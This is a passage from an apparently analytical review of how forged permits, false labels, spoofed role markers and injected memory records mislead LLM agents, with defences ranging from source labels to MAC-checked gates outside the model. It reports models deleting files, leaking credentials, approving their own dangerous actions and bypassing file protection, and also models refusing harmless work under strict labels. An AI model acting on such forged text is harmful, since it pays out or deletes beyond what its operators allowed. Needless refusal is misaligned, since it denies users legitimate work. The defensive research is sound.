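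### What readable labels do and do not prove

Leong also trained probes on four open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and got what looks like the opposite result. Each of 120 instructions appeared in four versions, labelled as coming from the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or memory. The probes identified the source with 97.5 to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and the layer, compared with 25% for guessing.

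The two sets of results are compatible. Leong kept the instruction's wording the same in all four versions, so nothing competed with the label. Ye and colleagues made the style suggest one role and the label another, and the style had more influence. The label apparently leaves a readable trace in the activations, but other features can outweigh it. Ye and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no boundary between roles exists inside the model, since their own probes learned to recognise roles from the labels alone.

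High probe accuracy on labels also doesn't show that a model represents which sources deserve trust. When Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes had been relying on the formatting. Leong then ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, fixing the analysis plan before collecting data. The test varied whether an instruction came from the user or a retrieved document, and whether the attribution was in the first or third person. Leong matched or balanced role markers, quotation marks and position between the two sources.

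The probes still separated the two sources with 95 to 100% accuracy, but they separated two synonymous phrasings of the same source just as well, so they could have been detecting the wording. They also scored above a preset threshold at the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, which triggered a rule that stopped the analysis. A probe trained on first-person attributions did about as well as guessing, or worse, on third-person ones, and vice versa. Leong treats the result as uninterpretable, so it is evidence neither for nor against an internal sense of where a text came from.

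Leong then tested whether adding the direction in activation space that separates system text from memory text would stop models from naming the deletion tool. It did not in any of 1,895 trials across seven models, but the intervention was probably too weak to show whether information about the source influences the action. In a repeat on Qwen2.5-32B, adding the direction left the output identical in all 400 trials. On Llama-3.3-70B, it changed the output in 26% of trials, about as often as a random direction did.

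A report that a model "knows" which text is the customer's is therefore weak reassurance for someone judging a refund agent. A probe may be able to read the correct label from the activations, but none of these experiments shows that the label determines whether the model calls the refund tool.

### False labels in a document

Neither set of probes tested the false statements that make up most forged permits. Zhu's experiments with imitation labels did, but they measured whether models disclosed a dummy credential rather than tool calls. Each model received the document, an instruction not to reveal exact values, and a user's request. Zhu compared each kind of label with a baseline that had the same instruction and credential but no such label, usually with 200 samples per condition.

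The labels worked mainly when the user pressed for an exact copy. Under that pressure, disclosure rose from 0.5% to 28% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 53% to 91.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. When a summary would satisfy the user, models more often redacted the credential or refused. The refund agent is under similar pressure, because a summary will not satisfy a customer who wants 350 pounds back.

Zhu also compared false labels with conventional injected commands. The table gives average disclosure in per cent:

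| Model | False labels | Injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The models at the top of the table often disclosed the credential even without a false label, so their high figures overstate the label's effect. In a related experiment, the baseline for Qwen3.5-397B was 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the clearest evidence of the effect because its baseline in this comparison was zero. The false labels were also harder to detect than the commands. One of two prompt-injection detectors flagged 2% of the labels and 73% of the commands, and the other flagged 68% of the labels and 100% of the commands.

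The label's meaning mattered, at least on Qwen3.5-397B. A label claiming that disclosure was allowed raised the disclosure rate from 68% to 91.5%, and one presenting the text as an administrator's runbook raised it to 85.5%. A meaningless label left the rate at 69%, and one forbidding quotation left it at 67%, so the model was not just responding to extra text near the credential.

Making a permit look official added little to its effect. Zhu also tested a mild permission to quote, without the metadata or policy wording of the other labels. It raised disclosure by 17.5 percentage points on DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 20.5 for the official-looking labels, and by 36 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 30. A developer who filters out imitation headers may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

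The most informative experiment kept the claim of authority the same and changed where it appeared:

| Position of the claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0% | 0% |
| In the system's text | 15% | 87% |
| In the document, as a label | 25% | 0% |
| In the document, as a quotation | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Low acted on the claim when it came from the system and ignored it when it came from the document, as a developer would want. This is evidence that not all models ignore the source. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed the credential more often when the claim came from the document, but quoting the same words removed the effect, so it did respond to how the claim was presented. Zhu presents this as evidence about behaviour and does not claim to have found an internal mechanism.

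Gemini's 0% result may not be stable. Zhu also ran the attack through a common kind of retrieval pipeline, in which software splits documents into chunks and gives the model those that best match the query. When the document carried an official-looking label, Gemini disclosed the credential in 0% of cases in one run and 29% in a rerun. DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest disclosure rate was 47% when the software matched chunks by meaning but 3% when it matched them by keywords, probably because splitting the document separated the label from the credential. This separation doesn't affect a forged permit in a delivery note, because the note arrives in the same record as the order.

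### Forged records, neutral notes and a colleague's request

Leong measured the tool calls of ten models, each acting as an agent that managed files in a workspace and had a tool for deleting them. The system prompt contained an instruction to follow the most authoritative instructions and no rule against deletion. Each model then received a record from the agent's memory containing a false claim of authority and an order to delete files. Each model received ten versions of the record fifteen times each, for 150 trials per model. The harness logged the delete calls without carrying them out.

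Leong ran these trials on 5 October 2026 and three days later added controls with other kinds of record. One was a neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing. Another copied the layout of the forged record but was marked low priority and required no action. In the last, a colleague who claimed no role or priority casually asked for the files to be deleted, saying that the directory held only old scratch files. The table gives the number of trials, out of 150, in which the model called the deletion tool. It covers only trials without an added instruction to look for forgeries.

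| Model | Forged authority | Neutral note | Same layout, no action required | Casual request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 84 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 79 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 0 | 19 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| o3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
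| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

Much of what looks like obedience to false authority is readiness to act on any text that appears in memory. In the controls, all ten models carried out a casual request that claimed no authority, and six did so more often than they obeyed the forged record. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano also called the deletion tool in more than half of the trials with a neutral note, often naming directories that they had made up. Without these controls, the "forged authority" column would give too simple a picture, in which four models obey any claim of authority, four sometimes do, and the two Claude models are immune.

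Deleting the files at a colleague's request was not a violation either, since no instruction forbade it. The casual request also included a reason, while the forged record included a claim of urgency, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of authority. But both kinds of record reached the models through the same memory message, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from no deletions to 150. Unless the model changed within three days, the difference must come from the records' contents. A model that ignored instructions because they came from memory would have ignored both.

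The model may have learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to identify the source of a text, a distinction that Ye and colleagues draw. An urgent notice full of priority markers resembles the attacks that developers train models to resist, while a polite message from a colleague does not. Leong did not test this explanation. If it is right, a customer who mentions in passing that a manager has agreed to the refund may succeed more often than one who imitates the policy engine's format.

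The numbers also depend heavily on how the harness presents the record. On 7 October Leong repeated the test with a single short record placed in a user message. GPT-5.5 then deleted in all 150 trials, up from 28, and o3 in 120, up from 21. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 15 to 3, and the Claude models stayed at zero. Leong reached the models through a gateway that may route or update them without notice, so changes in the models could explain some of the difference.

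### When a record lifts a prohibition

Leong's closest parallel to the refund agent is a smaller experiment. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access, and the user asked for a deletion anyway. Only the memory record differed between conditions. When the record listed the agent's permissions as temporarily elevated, the models called the deletion tool in 53 of 150 trials. They never called it in the other three conditions, which had 150 trials each: a record with an equally long practical reason for the deletion, a record that forbade it, and no record.

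In this experiment, the claim of permission had an effect of its own. When a rule forbade deletion, a good reason to delete was not enough, and deletions happened only when the prompt claimed that the rule had been lifted. A forged permit works the same way against the 200-pound limit. But nearly all the deletions came from GPT-4.1-mini, which deleted in all 50 trials. GPT-5.1 deleted in 3 of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none.

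In a repeat of the original test in Leong's paper, GPT-4.1-mini examined the record, found it plausible and acted on the forged claim. Two other models read the 150 responses, and they did not agree on any that treated the claim as false. The first version of the paper had reported the more troubling result that GPT-4.1-mini almost always recognised the claim as forged and acted on it anyway. The October version withdraws that reading. The original score came from a keyword search, which mostly matched sentences where the model denied that anything was fabricated. The repeat result fits the argument that the text alone cannot settle whether a permission is genuine.

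### Requests that count as their own approval

A model may also go ahead with an unapproved action when the prompt contains no false permit. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed operations five times, deciding whether to execute, ask about or refuse each one. Some were harmless file operations, some were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files, and others were dangerous but disguised, for example by an unusual way of writing a file path.

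Jing reports that the models permitted 78% of the openly dangerous operations and 95% of the disguised ones. One model (GPT-6 Astra, going by the figures for each model) treated a bare "please execute this" as authorisation and never refused anything. In the refund example, this would be like an agent treating the customer's request for 350 pounds as the approval it is supposed to look for.

These rates need a large qualification because Jing counted "ask" as permission to execute, reasoning that an agent working alone could approve its own request. A model that never refuses therefore scores 100% however often it asks. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67% of all its calls, including the harmless ones, and to ask in 33%. In a shop where "ask" sends the case to a manager, asking is the correct response to a large refund, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how such a shop would fare.

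The disguised operations are flawed as evidence for a different reason. A model may permit one because it does not recognise what the command does, whatever it believes about authorisation. Most of the cases also contained no forged permit.

Two of Jing's other results do not depend on how "ask" is counted. Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28% of calls about harmless operations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63%, so the instruction that failed to stop dangerous actions also interrupted ordinary work. Even with the sampling temperature at zero, which should make the output as repeatable as possible, the five judgements of a case agreed in only 49 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A customer whose request fails once may therefore get a different answer by sending it again.

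### Whether helpfulness explains the rest

A common explanation is that developers train models to complete tasks, so a model will usually proceed if it finds a plausible reason to. Several results fit this explanation. All ten of Leong's models carried out a polite request that nothing prohibited. Two of the monitors in Hu's experiments approved about three-quarters of risky actions even without a claim of authorisation. Zhu's false labels worked best when the user wanted something that only an unsafe answer could provide.

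Helpfulness training explains other results less well. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano called the deletion tool after notes that contained no request, and it is hard to see whom that would help. A simpler explanation may be that a maintenance note and an available deletion tool are enough to make a deletion call a likely continuation of the text. Leong also instructed the models in the system prompt to follow the most authoritative instructions, which may partly explain why some acted on the forged records. The Claude models, which are also trained to be helpful, never acted on those records.

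Leong lists a bias from training among several possible explanations and leaves them for future work. Another possible explanation is a gap between what the model represents internally and what it does. None of these four studies tested the helpfulness explanation directly, which would mean giving one model the same records at successive stages of its training and checking whether unauthorised calls become more frequent as it learns to follow instructions.

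A developer can choose between a gate and an in-prompt check without waiting for the answer. Better training could make a model more cautious about claims of approval, and the differences between models suggest that it already has. But caution does not help against a forged permit that matches a genuine one, because a refund agent would have to refuse both, which would make it useless to the shop.

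## Protecting permits that still pass through the prompt

Some developers cannot add a gate straight away, for example because another company runs the harness. They can still make a forged permit less likely to work by labelling each piece of text with its source, or by instructing the model to examine claims before acting on them. These measures leave the decision with the model, so developers need to know how much each one lowers the failure rate and how an attacker could get around it.

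### Labelling messages with their source

The simplest protection is a line that the harness writes above a message to state where it came from. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested such labels on messages sent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other. A2A identifies the sender in a header of the web request, outside the message. Nothing cryptographic ties that identity to the text that the model reads, so the model has only the label's wording as evidence of who sent the message.

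Han compared a weak label, which stated only that the message had arrived through A2A, with a strong one. The strong label named the sending agent, described the message as untrusted and included an instruction not to follow any instructions in the message, and the system prompt repeated the warning. The attack asked the agent to install a tool that would send a decoy secret file to the attacker. In half of the main trials, the attacker also added a line above the request claiming that the user had sent it directly.

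Han ran the trials on three harnesses with five models each. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the model did not refuse, whether or not a later control stopped the attack. Hermes has the strong label built in, so it had no unlabelled condition.

| Harness | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 28 | 86 | 23 |
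| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 13 | 49 | 52 |
| Hermes | not tested | 72 | 34 | 71 | 52 |

The strong label helped a great deal against the plain attack. On Claude Code, adding the forged line removed most of that benefit and left the strong label no better than the weak one. On OpenClaw, the forged line had no significant effect under the strong label. The harnesses differ in many ways, including where they place the label, so the experiment does not show which difference matters. A developer cannot assume that a label tested in one harness will work in another.

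The unlabelled trials took place on different days from the labelled ones. When Han compared no label with the weak label again within one day, the reductions were only 10 and 17 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. The attacker also never adapted the attack to the label. The results are therefore better evidence that labelling helps than of how much it helps.

Other text in the context can outweigh a label. Han tested this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in four combinations of harness, label and attack, giving the agent a memory of a similar task that had either succeeded or failed. Remembering a success raised the rate of non-refusal from 40 to 81%, and remembering a failure lowered it to 6%. On Claude Code with the strong label and no forged line, remembering a success raised the rate from 10 to 80%. For the refund agent, a note that last month's large refund went through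 without trouble might weaken a warning about the customer's message.

Strong labels can also interfere with legitimate work. On OpenClaw, the agent completed every harmless task with or without the label. On Claude Code, the label cut GLM-5.3's success rate at registering a harmless calculator tool from 100% to 0%, because the model refused every request. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because the harness's own file protection stopped it. MiniMax-M3 still completed every registration, but in several trials it used the command line to get around that protection.

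Han's attacker gave an order and lied about who had sent it. A source label helps only indirectly against a false statement that a manager approved a refund, because the model can identify the customer as the writer of the delivery note and still treat its claim as true.

### Role markers that ordinary text cannot reproduce

Harnesses also label each message with a role to show the model who supplied it. Many models mark roles with special tokens that only the software formatting the conversation can insert. If a customer types the same characters, the software turns them into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify every speaker correctly by finding the last genuine marker before the text and reading the role that follows it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, even a two-layer network could implement this rule.

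Current models do not follow it reliably. The researchers put imitation markers and a fake user message inside tool results in AgentDojo's workspace tasks, then measured how often each model carried out the fake message's requests. Models refuse some requests whoever makes them, so the researchers also measured how often each model carried out the same requests when they came from the real user. The table gives both rates in per cent.

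| Model | Request from the real user | Forged request in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

Four of the six models obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one. In a simpler test with everyday tasks such as editing a calendar, the attack succeeded 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time on every other model. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into the tool result. A harness can make the attack harder by removing or escaping text that resembles a marker, and there is little reason not to. But the attacker can still imitate the way users write.

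The researchers separated these two cues by asking models who had sent a passage. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but passages that merely sounded like another speaker hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by how a passage sounded. The combined attack probably works so well because it supplies both cues.

Training a model to resist misleading style may not protect it against imitation markers, or vice versa. The researchers trained a small model to resist messages whose style suggested the wrong speaker, and it came to rely on markers instead, without distinguishing real ones from imitations. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against each cue separately. Training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading style. Training against misleading style raised accuracy against a few kinds of imitation marker, to 36% at best, but did not help against imitations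 of Qwen's own format. A supplier's claim that its model resists prompt injection is therefore weak evidence unless the supplier says which imitations it tested.

### Detecting a confused role

The harness assigns each message its role, so if it could also detect which role the model had inferred, it could stop whenever the two differed. The researchers first tried asking the model who had written each passage. This worked until the attacker added an instruction to attribute the whole message to the tool. The check then missed nearly all of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and three-quarters of those on Qwen3.5-27B.

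Their second method uses probes that read the model's activations and estimate whether it is treating each token as tool output. If a probe finds that the model is treating part of a tool result as something else, the harness flags the message. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, without attacks. The probes still almost perfectly separated clean conversations from ones with unfamiliar attacks, including attacks that had evaded the first method. At false-alarm rates up to 1%, they outperformed probes trained on examples of attacks.

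This is the most promising in-prompt protection for detecting impersonation, but it has two limits for a refund agent. The shop needs access to the model's activations, so with a hosted model it would have to rely on the provider to run the probes. The probes also detect only confusion about roles, so they would miss a delivery note or a customer's chat message that plainly says a manager approved the refund, since neither impersonates anyone.

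### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules that address part of this problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority" by default. The model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them authority.

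That exception matters for the refund agent because, if the developer writes "issue large refunds only when the context shows an approval", the model could treat any text that shows an approval as having authority. It is safer for the developer to name the one message that contains the policy engine's verdict and state that no other statement of approval counts. The developer can also put the verdict in a developer message, which ranks above anything the customer writes. The application sets the role, so a customer cannot create a genuine developer message by typing one, but the results on role spoofing suggest that an imitation may still fool the model.

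*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs". Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands it must obey. When one Claude agent delegates work to another, whatever the second agent returns is also a conversational input. Anthropic also wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

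An approval relayed by another agent is therefore a report that somebody approved something. If the second agent tells Claude, the refund agent, that a manager agreed to the 350 pounds, Claude does not have to obey, but it still has to decide whether to believe the report. Anthropic leaves that partly to Claude's judgement. For example, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established tool but should doubt an unreliable website.

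Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, and Anthropic gives a similar caveat about Claude. A developer can use the rules to decide where to place a verdict in the context, but has to test whether a particular model follows them.

### Signatures that only the model sees

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose putting security information into the prompt. Their framework wraps each user message and tool result in tags that show where it came from. Each tag can also contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from details such as the text's origin and content. Code can compare the hash with the text before the model reads it and reject any text that someone has changed. Further instructions in the prompt tell the model to treat everything inside the tags as untrusted.

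The comparison in code works even if the model treats a forged permit as real, and the framework can also restrict tool calls in code. The tags and instructions work only if the model follows them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret them differently and that small models may not reason well enough to use them. They illustrate the framework with scenarios such as a fraudulent invoice, but leave benchmarks of how well it protects the context to later work.

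If only the model sees the hash, it doesn't show that the permit is genuine. A model cannot recompute a MAC without the secret key, which must stay out of the context. With a digital signature, the harness could safely show the model the public key, but checking the signature would require long, exact calculations that language models are not built to do in text. An attacker can therefore write any plausible string of characters in the right place, or copy a genuine one from an earlier message.

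Giving the model a tool that checks signatures helps only partly. The tool does check the signature, but its result returns to the context as text, like any other permit, and an attacker can write "signature valid" in a delivery note. The check protects the payment only if the code that runs the check also decides whether the payment goes ahead.

Leong tested a signed token of this kind, placed in the system prompt with an instruction that dangerous tool calls required it. In one version, a legitimate component had signed a memory record without detecting that an attacker had written a deletion order inside it. Four models tried to carry out the deletion in 62 to 100% of trials. Leong calls the token in the prompt "advisory", because the model can ignore it, and relies on a separate check in code to stop the call.

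### Asking the model to inspect the claim first

A developer can also instruct the model to examine a claim of authority before acting on it. Leong added two such instructions to the file-deletion test, using the same forged memory records. In the shorter one, Leong asked the model to analyse the record and report its findings. In the longer one, Leong listed signs of forgery, asked whether the claims seemed authentic or fabricated, and then told the model to proceed with the user's request. The table gives the number of trials in which the model called the deletion tool.

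| Model | No instruction | Shorter instruction | Longer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (150 trials each) | 150 | 6 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (150 trials each) | 150 | 135 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (150 trials each) | 150 | 10 | 58 |
| Seven other models together (1,050 trials each) | 254 | 0 | 0 |

On seven models, each instruction stopped every deletion. On GPT-4.1-mini, the shorter instruction stopped nearly all of them and the longer one stopped none. Leong tested six versions of the instruction on that model, with different combinations of the list of signs, the permission to proceed and the balanced question. Deletions ranged from 7 to 150 out of 150. An instruction that sounds more thorough can therefore stop far fewer deletions, particularly if it also gives the model permission to proceed.

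Two other models judged whether each response expressed doubt about the claim. Models given either instruction deleted the files 509 times, and both judges found doubt in only 25 of those responses, which contained just 12 different texts. The judges found doubt in 2,508 responses, so about 1% of the responses with doubt also deleted the files. In this test, the inspection mostly failed because it produced no doubt.

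A third wording, from an earlier version of the experiment, gave different results again. It reduced deletions from 150 to none on GPT-5.5 and from 133 to none on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4.1-mini still deleted in all 150 trials. Hu's instruction to count only verified authorisation also had uneven effects across monitors.

The inspection also causes false alarms. With the shorter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt about a neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing in all 150 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 101. An instruction to look for forgery evidently makes some models suspicious of whatever they read. A refund agent that behaved like this might question the policy engine's genuine approvals as readily as a customer's false ones. The developer should test the instruction on genuine permits too, and count how many legitimate refunds it delays.

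### Defences that depend on the attacker's wording

Other instructions in the prompt can work very well against a fixed attack. In one of Leong's tests, a verification procedure in the prompt reduced GPT-4.1-mini's deletions from 100% to 1%, and three other models made no deletions. An explicit prohibition can also help. When the system prompt allowed only reading, o4-mini's deletions under one fixed attack fell from 96% to 40.5%, although the user's request also differed between conditions.

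But an attacker can change the wording. Leong had a language model rewrite the attack repeatedly, without showing it the text of the defence. Within 50 attempts, this produced a version that always got past the strongest single instruction tested on GPT-4.1-mini. The same approach failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in all 900 attempts, so the choice of model mattered more here than the defensive wording.

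Testing with only one attack can be misleading. GPT-5.5 never deleted when the record contained urgent markers of system authority, but it deleted in 81% of trials when a polite notice said that the cleanup had been approved through normal channels. It deleted in 84% when a calm request claimed no authority at all, so it was apparently refusing because of the alarming style more than the lack of authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three such rewrites but deleted in 69% of trials when the order was the third item in a routine task list. A developer who tests the refund agent only with dramatic forgeries could miss the versions that work.

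The results may also go out of date without any change to the prompt. Under one fixed set of conditions, GPT-4.1 deleted in 16 of 74 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 1 of 126 on another, although both had the same model name. The developer would need to repeat the tests regularly, and even then could not be sure the next customer's request would reach the configuration they tested.

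### Letting unauthenticated text only restrict the agent

One design rule avoids having to judge whether a claim is genuine: unauthenticated text may make the agent more cautious, but it may never widen what the agent can do. Let *A* be the set of actions that authenticated sources allow, and let *R*(*t*) be the set of actions that remain after the restrictions in some unauthenticated text *t*. The agent may then perform only the actions in

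*A* ∩ *R*(*t*).

This set cannot contain anything outside *A*, whatever the attacker writes. If *A* excludes refunds above 200 pounds, a forged approval cannot add them. If a customer writes that they no longer want the refund, the agent can stop without checking who wrote the message, because stopping is always within *A*.

Leong's experiment with read-only access shows why the rule is needed. A record claiming that the agent's permissions had increased was enough to make GPT-4.1-mini delete files. Han's memory results give some evidence that text can also restrict an agent, since a remembered failure made DeepSeek V4 Pro refuse more often. Under the rule, the harness could count a remembered failure against an action but would give no weight to a remembered success.

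Text that sounds cautious can still allow the agent to do more. "Do not bother the manager with this refund" forbids a message, but it also removes a check. So does a request to turn off notifications or leave an entry out of the log. The rule therefore has to cover checks as well as actions, so that unauthenticated text can add checks but not remove them.

The rule also doesn't prevent misuse within *A*. A customer might persuade the agent to pay 350 pounds as two refunds of 175 pounds, each under the limit, unless *A* also limits the total for an order. An attacker can also use the rule to block legitimate refunds by forging a refusal. For payments, wrongly refusing is usually better than wrongly paying, since the shop can pay a delayed refund later but may not recover money it has sent to the wrong person.

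The larger difficulty is that the rule also applies to genuine permits. If the policy engine's verdict reaches the model only as unauthenticated text, it cannot widen what the agent may do, so the agent can never issue a refund above 200 pounds. A developer might make an exception for the message that contains the verdict, but then the model has to recognise that message, and a good enough imitation will pass. Writing the rule into the system prompt also relies on the model, which may not follow it.

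A shop without a full gate can still apply a crude version of the rule by giving the agent a payment account that rejects any refund above 200 pounds, capping the total refunded for each order, and having staff issue larger refunds themselves. Even if a forged permit fools the agent, it can't pay out more than these limits allow. To automate larger refunds again, the shop needs a way for the manager's approval to reach the payment system without passing through the model.

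## Moving the decision to a gate outside the prompt

The shop can automate refunds above 200 pounds again by using the gated design, in which code outside the model checks each refund before paying it. Developers usually have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public source code of LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised before the tool runs. A correctly formatted refund call therefore goes through even if it names an attacker's account. The audit covered specific versions of the public code, and Stripe may do further checks on its own servers.

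### From a proposed refund to a payment

The gate works as follows:

1. The model proposes an action *a* by outputting a tool call.
2. Code rewrites *a* in a standard form, so that each action has only one representation.
3. The policy engine evaluates *a* against the trusted state *s*, which consists of rules and records that neither the model nor an outsider can alter.
4. If the rules allow the action, the engine writes a permit *P* that describes it and computes the tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *P*) with the secret key *k*.
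5. The engine sends *P* and *t* to the gate by a path that does not pass through the model.
6. The gate recomputes the tag, checks that *P* describes the action it is about to carry out, and then carries it out.

If the permit is missing, the tag does not match or any step ends in an error, the gate refuses.

In the refund example, the model outputs a call to refund 350 pounds for the broken coffee machine. Code converts the amount to 35,000 pence and takes the payee from the order record, so the model doesn't control where the money goes. The policy engine confirms that the customer paid 350 pounds and has not been refunded, but it finds no manager's approval, so it issues no permit and the gate blocks the payment. The customer's claim that a manager approved has no effect, because neither the engine nor the gate reads the conversation.

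Later, a manager logs in to the staff system and approves the refund, which adds a record to *s*. When the model proposes the refund again, the engine finds the approval and issues a permit for 35,000 pence to the customer's card. The gate verifies the permit and pays. If someone changes the call after the engine has approved it, the permit no longer matches it. The permit also needs further fields to ensure that it works only once.

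The permit does not pass through the model, because the model could leak a copy that someone could reuse. If the engine and the gate are one program, there is no permit to send, so steps 4 and 5 are unnecessary. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* proposes a gate, ScopeGate, that works this way.

### What the gate guarantees

Let *V*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if the policy engine allows action *a* in trusted state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The context is not an input to *V*, so if two contexts lead the model to propose the same action in the same trusted state, the verdict is the same, whatever either context claims about approvals.

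The gate can also distinguish the two days in the earlier example, where the contexts were identical, because *s* contains an approval on Monday but not on Tuesday.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) states a similar guarantee for a gate between agents and company databases, along with the conditions it depends on. For example, the platform must identify the agent by something other than the call's arguments, every request and response must pass through the gate, and the gate must deny any call that matches no permission.

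The trusted state *s* also needs protection. Suppose the refund agent can add notes to an order, and the policy engine checks those notes for approvals. A customer could then persuade the agent to write a false approval there. The guarantee would no longer help, because the context would have changed *s*.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested five models on a harmless log with an instruction buried in the middle to send data to an outsider. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long but attempted the transfer at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. The gate blocked all 12 attempts across all models and lengths. The gate checks the caller and the action, so the length of the log doesn't affect the result.

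The tag protects the permit from forgery. Suppose the tag is 128 bits long and ideal, so that without the key every possible tag for a new permit is equally likely. One guess succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>128</sup>, and *q* guesses succeed with probability at most about *q*/2<sup>128</sup>. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a year would have about a 10<sup>−22</sup> chance of success. Leong points out that in practice security also depends on how strong the actual MAC is, whether the key stays secret and whether the code has mistakes.

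The context can still influence which action the model proposes, so a customer may persuade the agent to request a refund that the rules allow but the shop would not want, and the gate will approve it.

### What the trusted records have to remember

The policy engine can only be as accurate as its records, and a list of who may currently approve refunds is not always enough. Suppose the shop's owner lets a regional manager approve large refunds, and the regional manager passes this authority to a store manager. The owner may also have authorised the store manager directly. The list is the same in either case, since both managers can approve large refunds. But if the owner withdraws the regional manager's authority, the store manager keeps it only if the owner also granted it directly.

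Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* how much a system must remember to handle such cases. In a chain of *N* members of staff, the owner authorises the first, the first authorises the second, and so on. Anyone can also directly authorise people further down the chain. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and none of them changes who can approve refunds now. But each could decide a future case, because if the other routes to a person disappear, that person keeps the authority only if the extra grant exists.

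The system therefore has to distinguish at least 2<sup>*N*(*N* − 1)/2</sup> histories. For 20 members of staff, that takes 190 bits, which a database can easily store. The simplest solution is to store the grants themselves and work out the current approvers from them.

A short summary can easily lose these distinctions. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 32 pairs of cases that differed only in their history and had opposite correct answers. With the full history, the model answered both cases correctly in 30 pairs. With an extract of at most 256 tokens, it never answered both correctly, because the two extracts in each pair were identical.

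### Keeping model output out of the policy

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* requires that no part of the policy come directly or indirectly from a model's output. This covers rules a model writes in advance, values it supplies at the start of a session, and updates it makes while the system is running. Otherwise, an attacker who can influence the model's call could also influence the rule that determines whether the call is allowed.

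This already happened in the tests of Progent after compaction, where a model derived the policy from a summary containing the attacker's account number. The same could happen in the shop if a model reads incoming emails overnight and updates the list of trusted payees. When a customer later asks for a refund, the gate's records would not show that the new payee came from an attacker's email.

The paper also requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation. The shop can fix the 200-pound limit and the list of people who may approve refunds, but a manager may need to approve a refund partway through. The shop can treat that approval as a new record in the trusted state, provided the record comes from the staff system and not from anything a model wrote.

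A complete ban on model-written rules may be stricter than necessary. If a person reads and understands a rule that a model drafted, the attacker also has to get a bad rule past that person. But reviewers make mistakes, and one bad rule would affect every later session.

The risk is lower if the model's rules can only restrict the agent further. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the owner of the data sets the limit on what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only narrow that limit. A badly written or manipulated agent policy could therefore block legitimate refunds but could not allow a refund that the owner's policy forbids.

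### Checking records or checking calls

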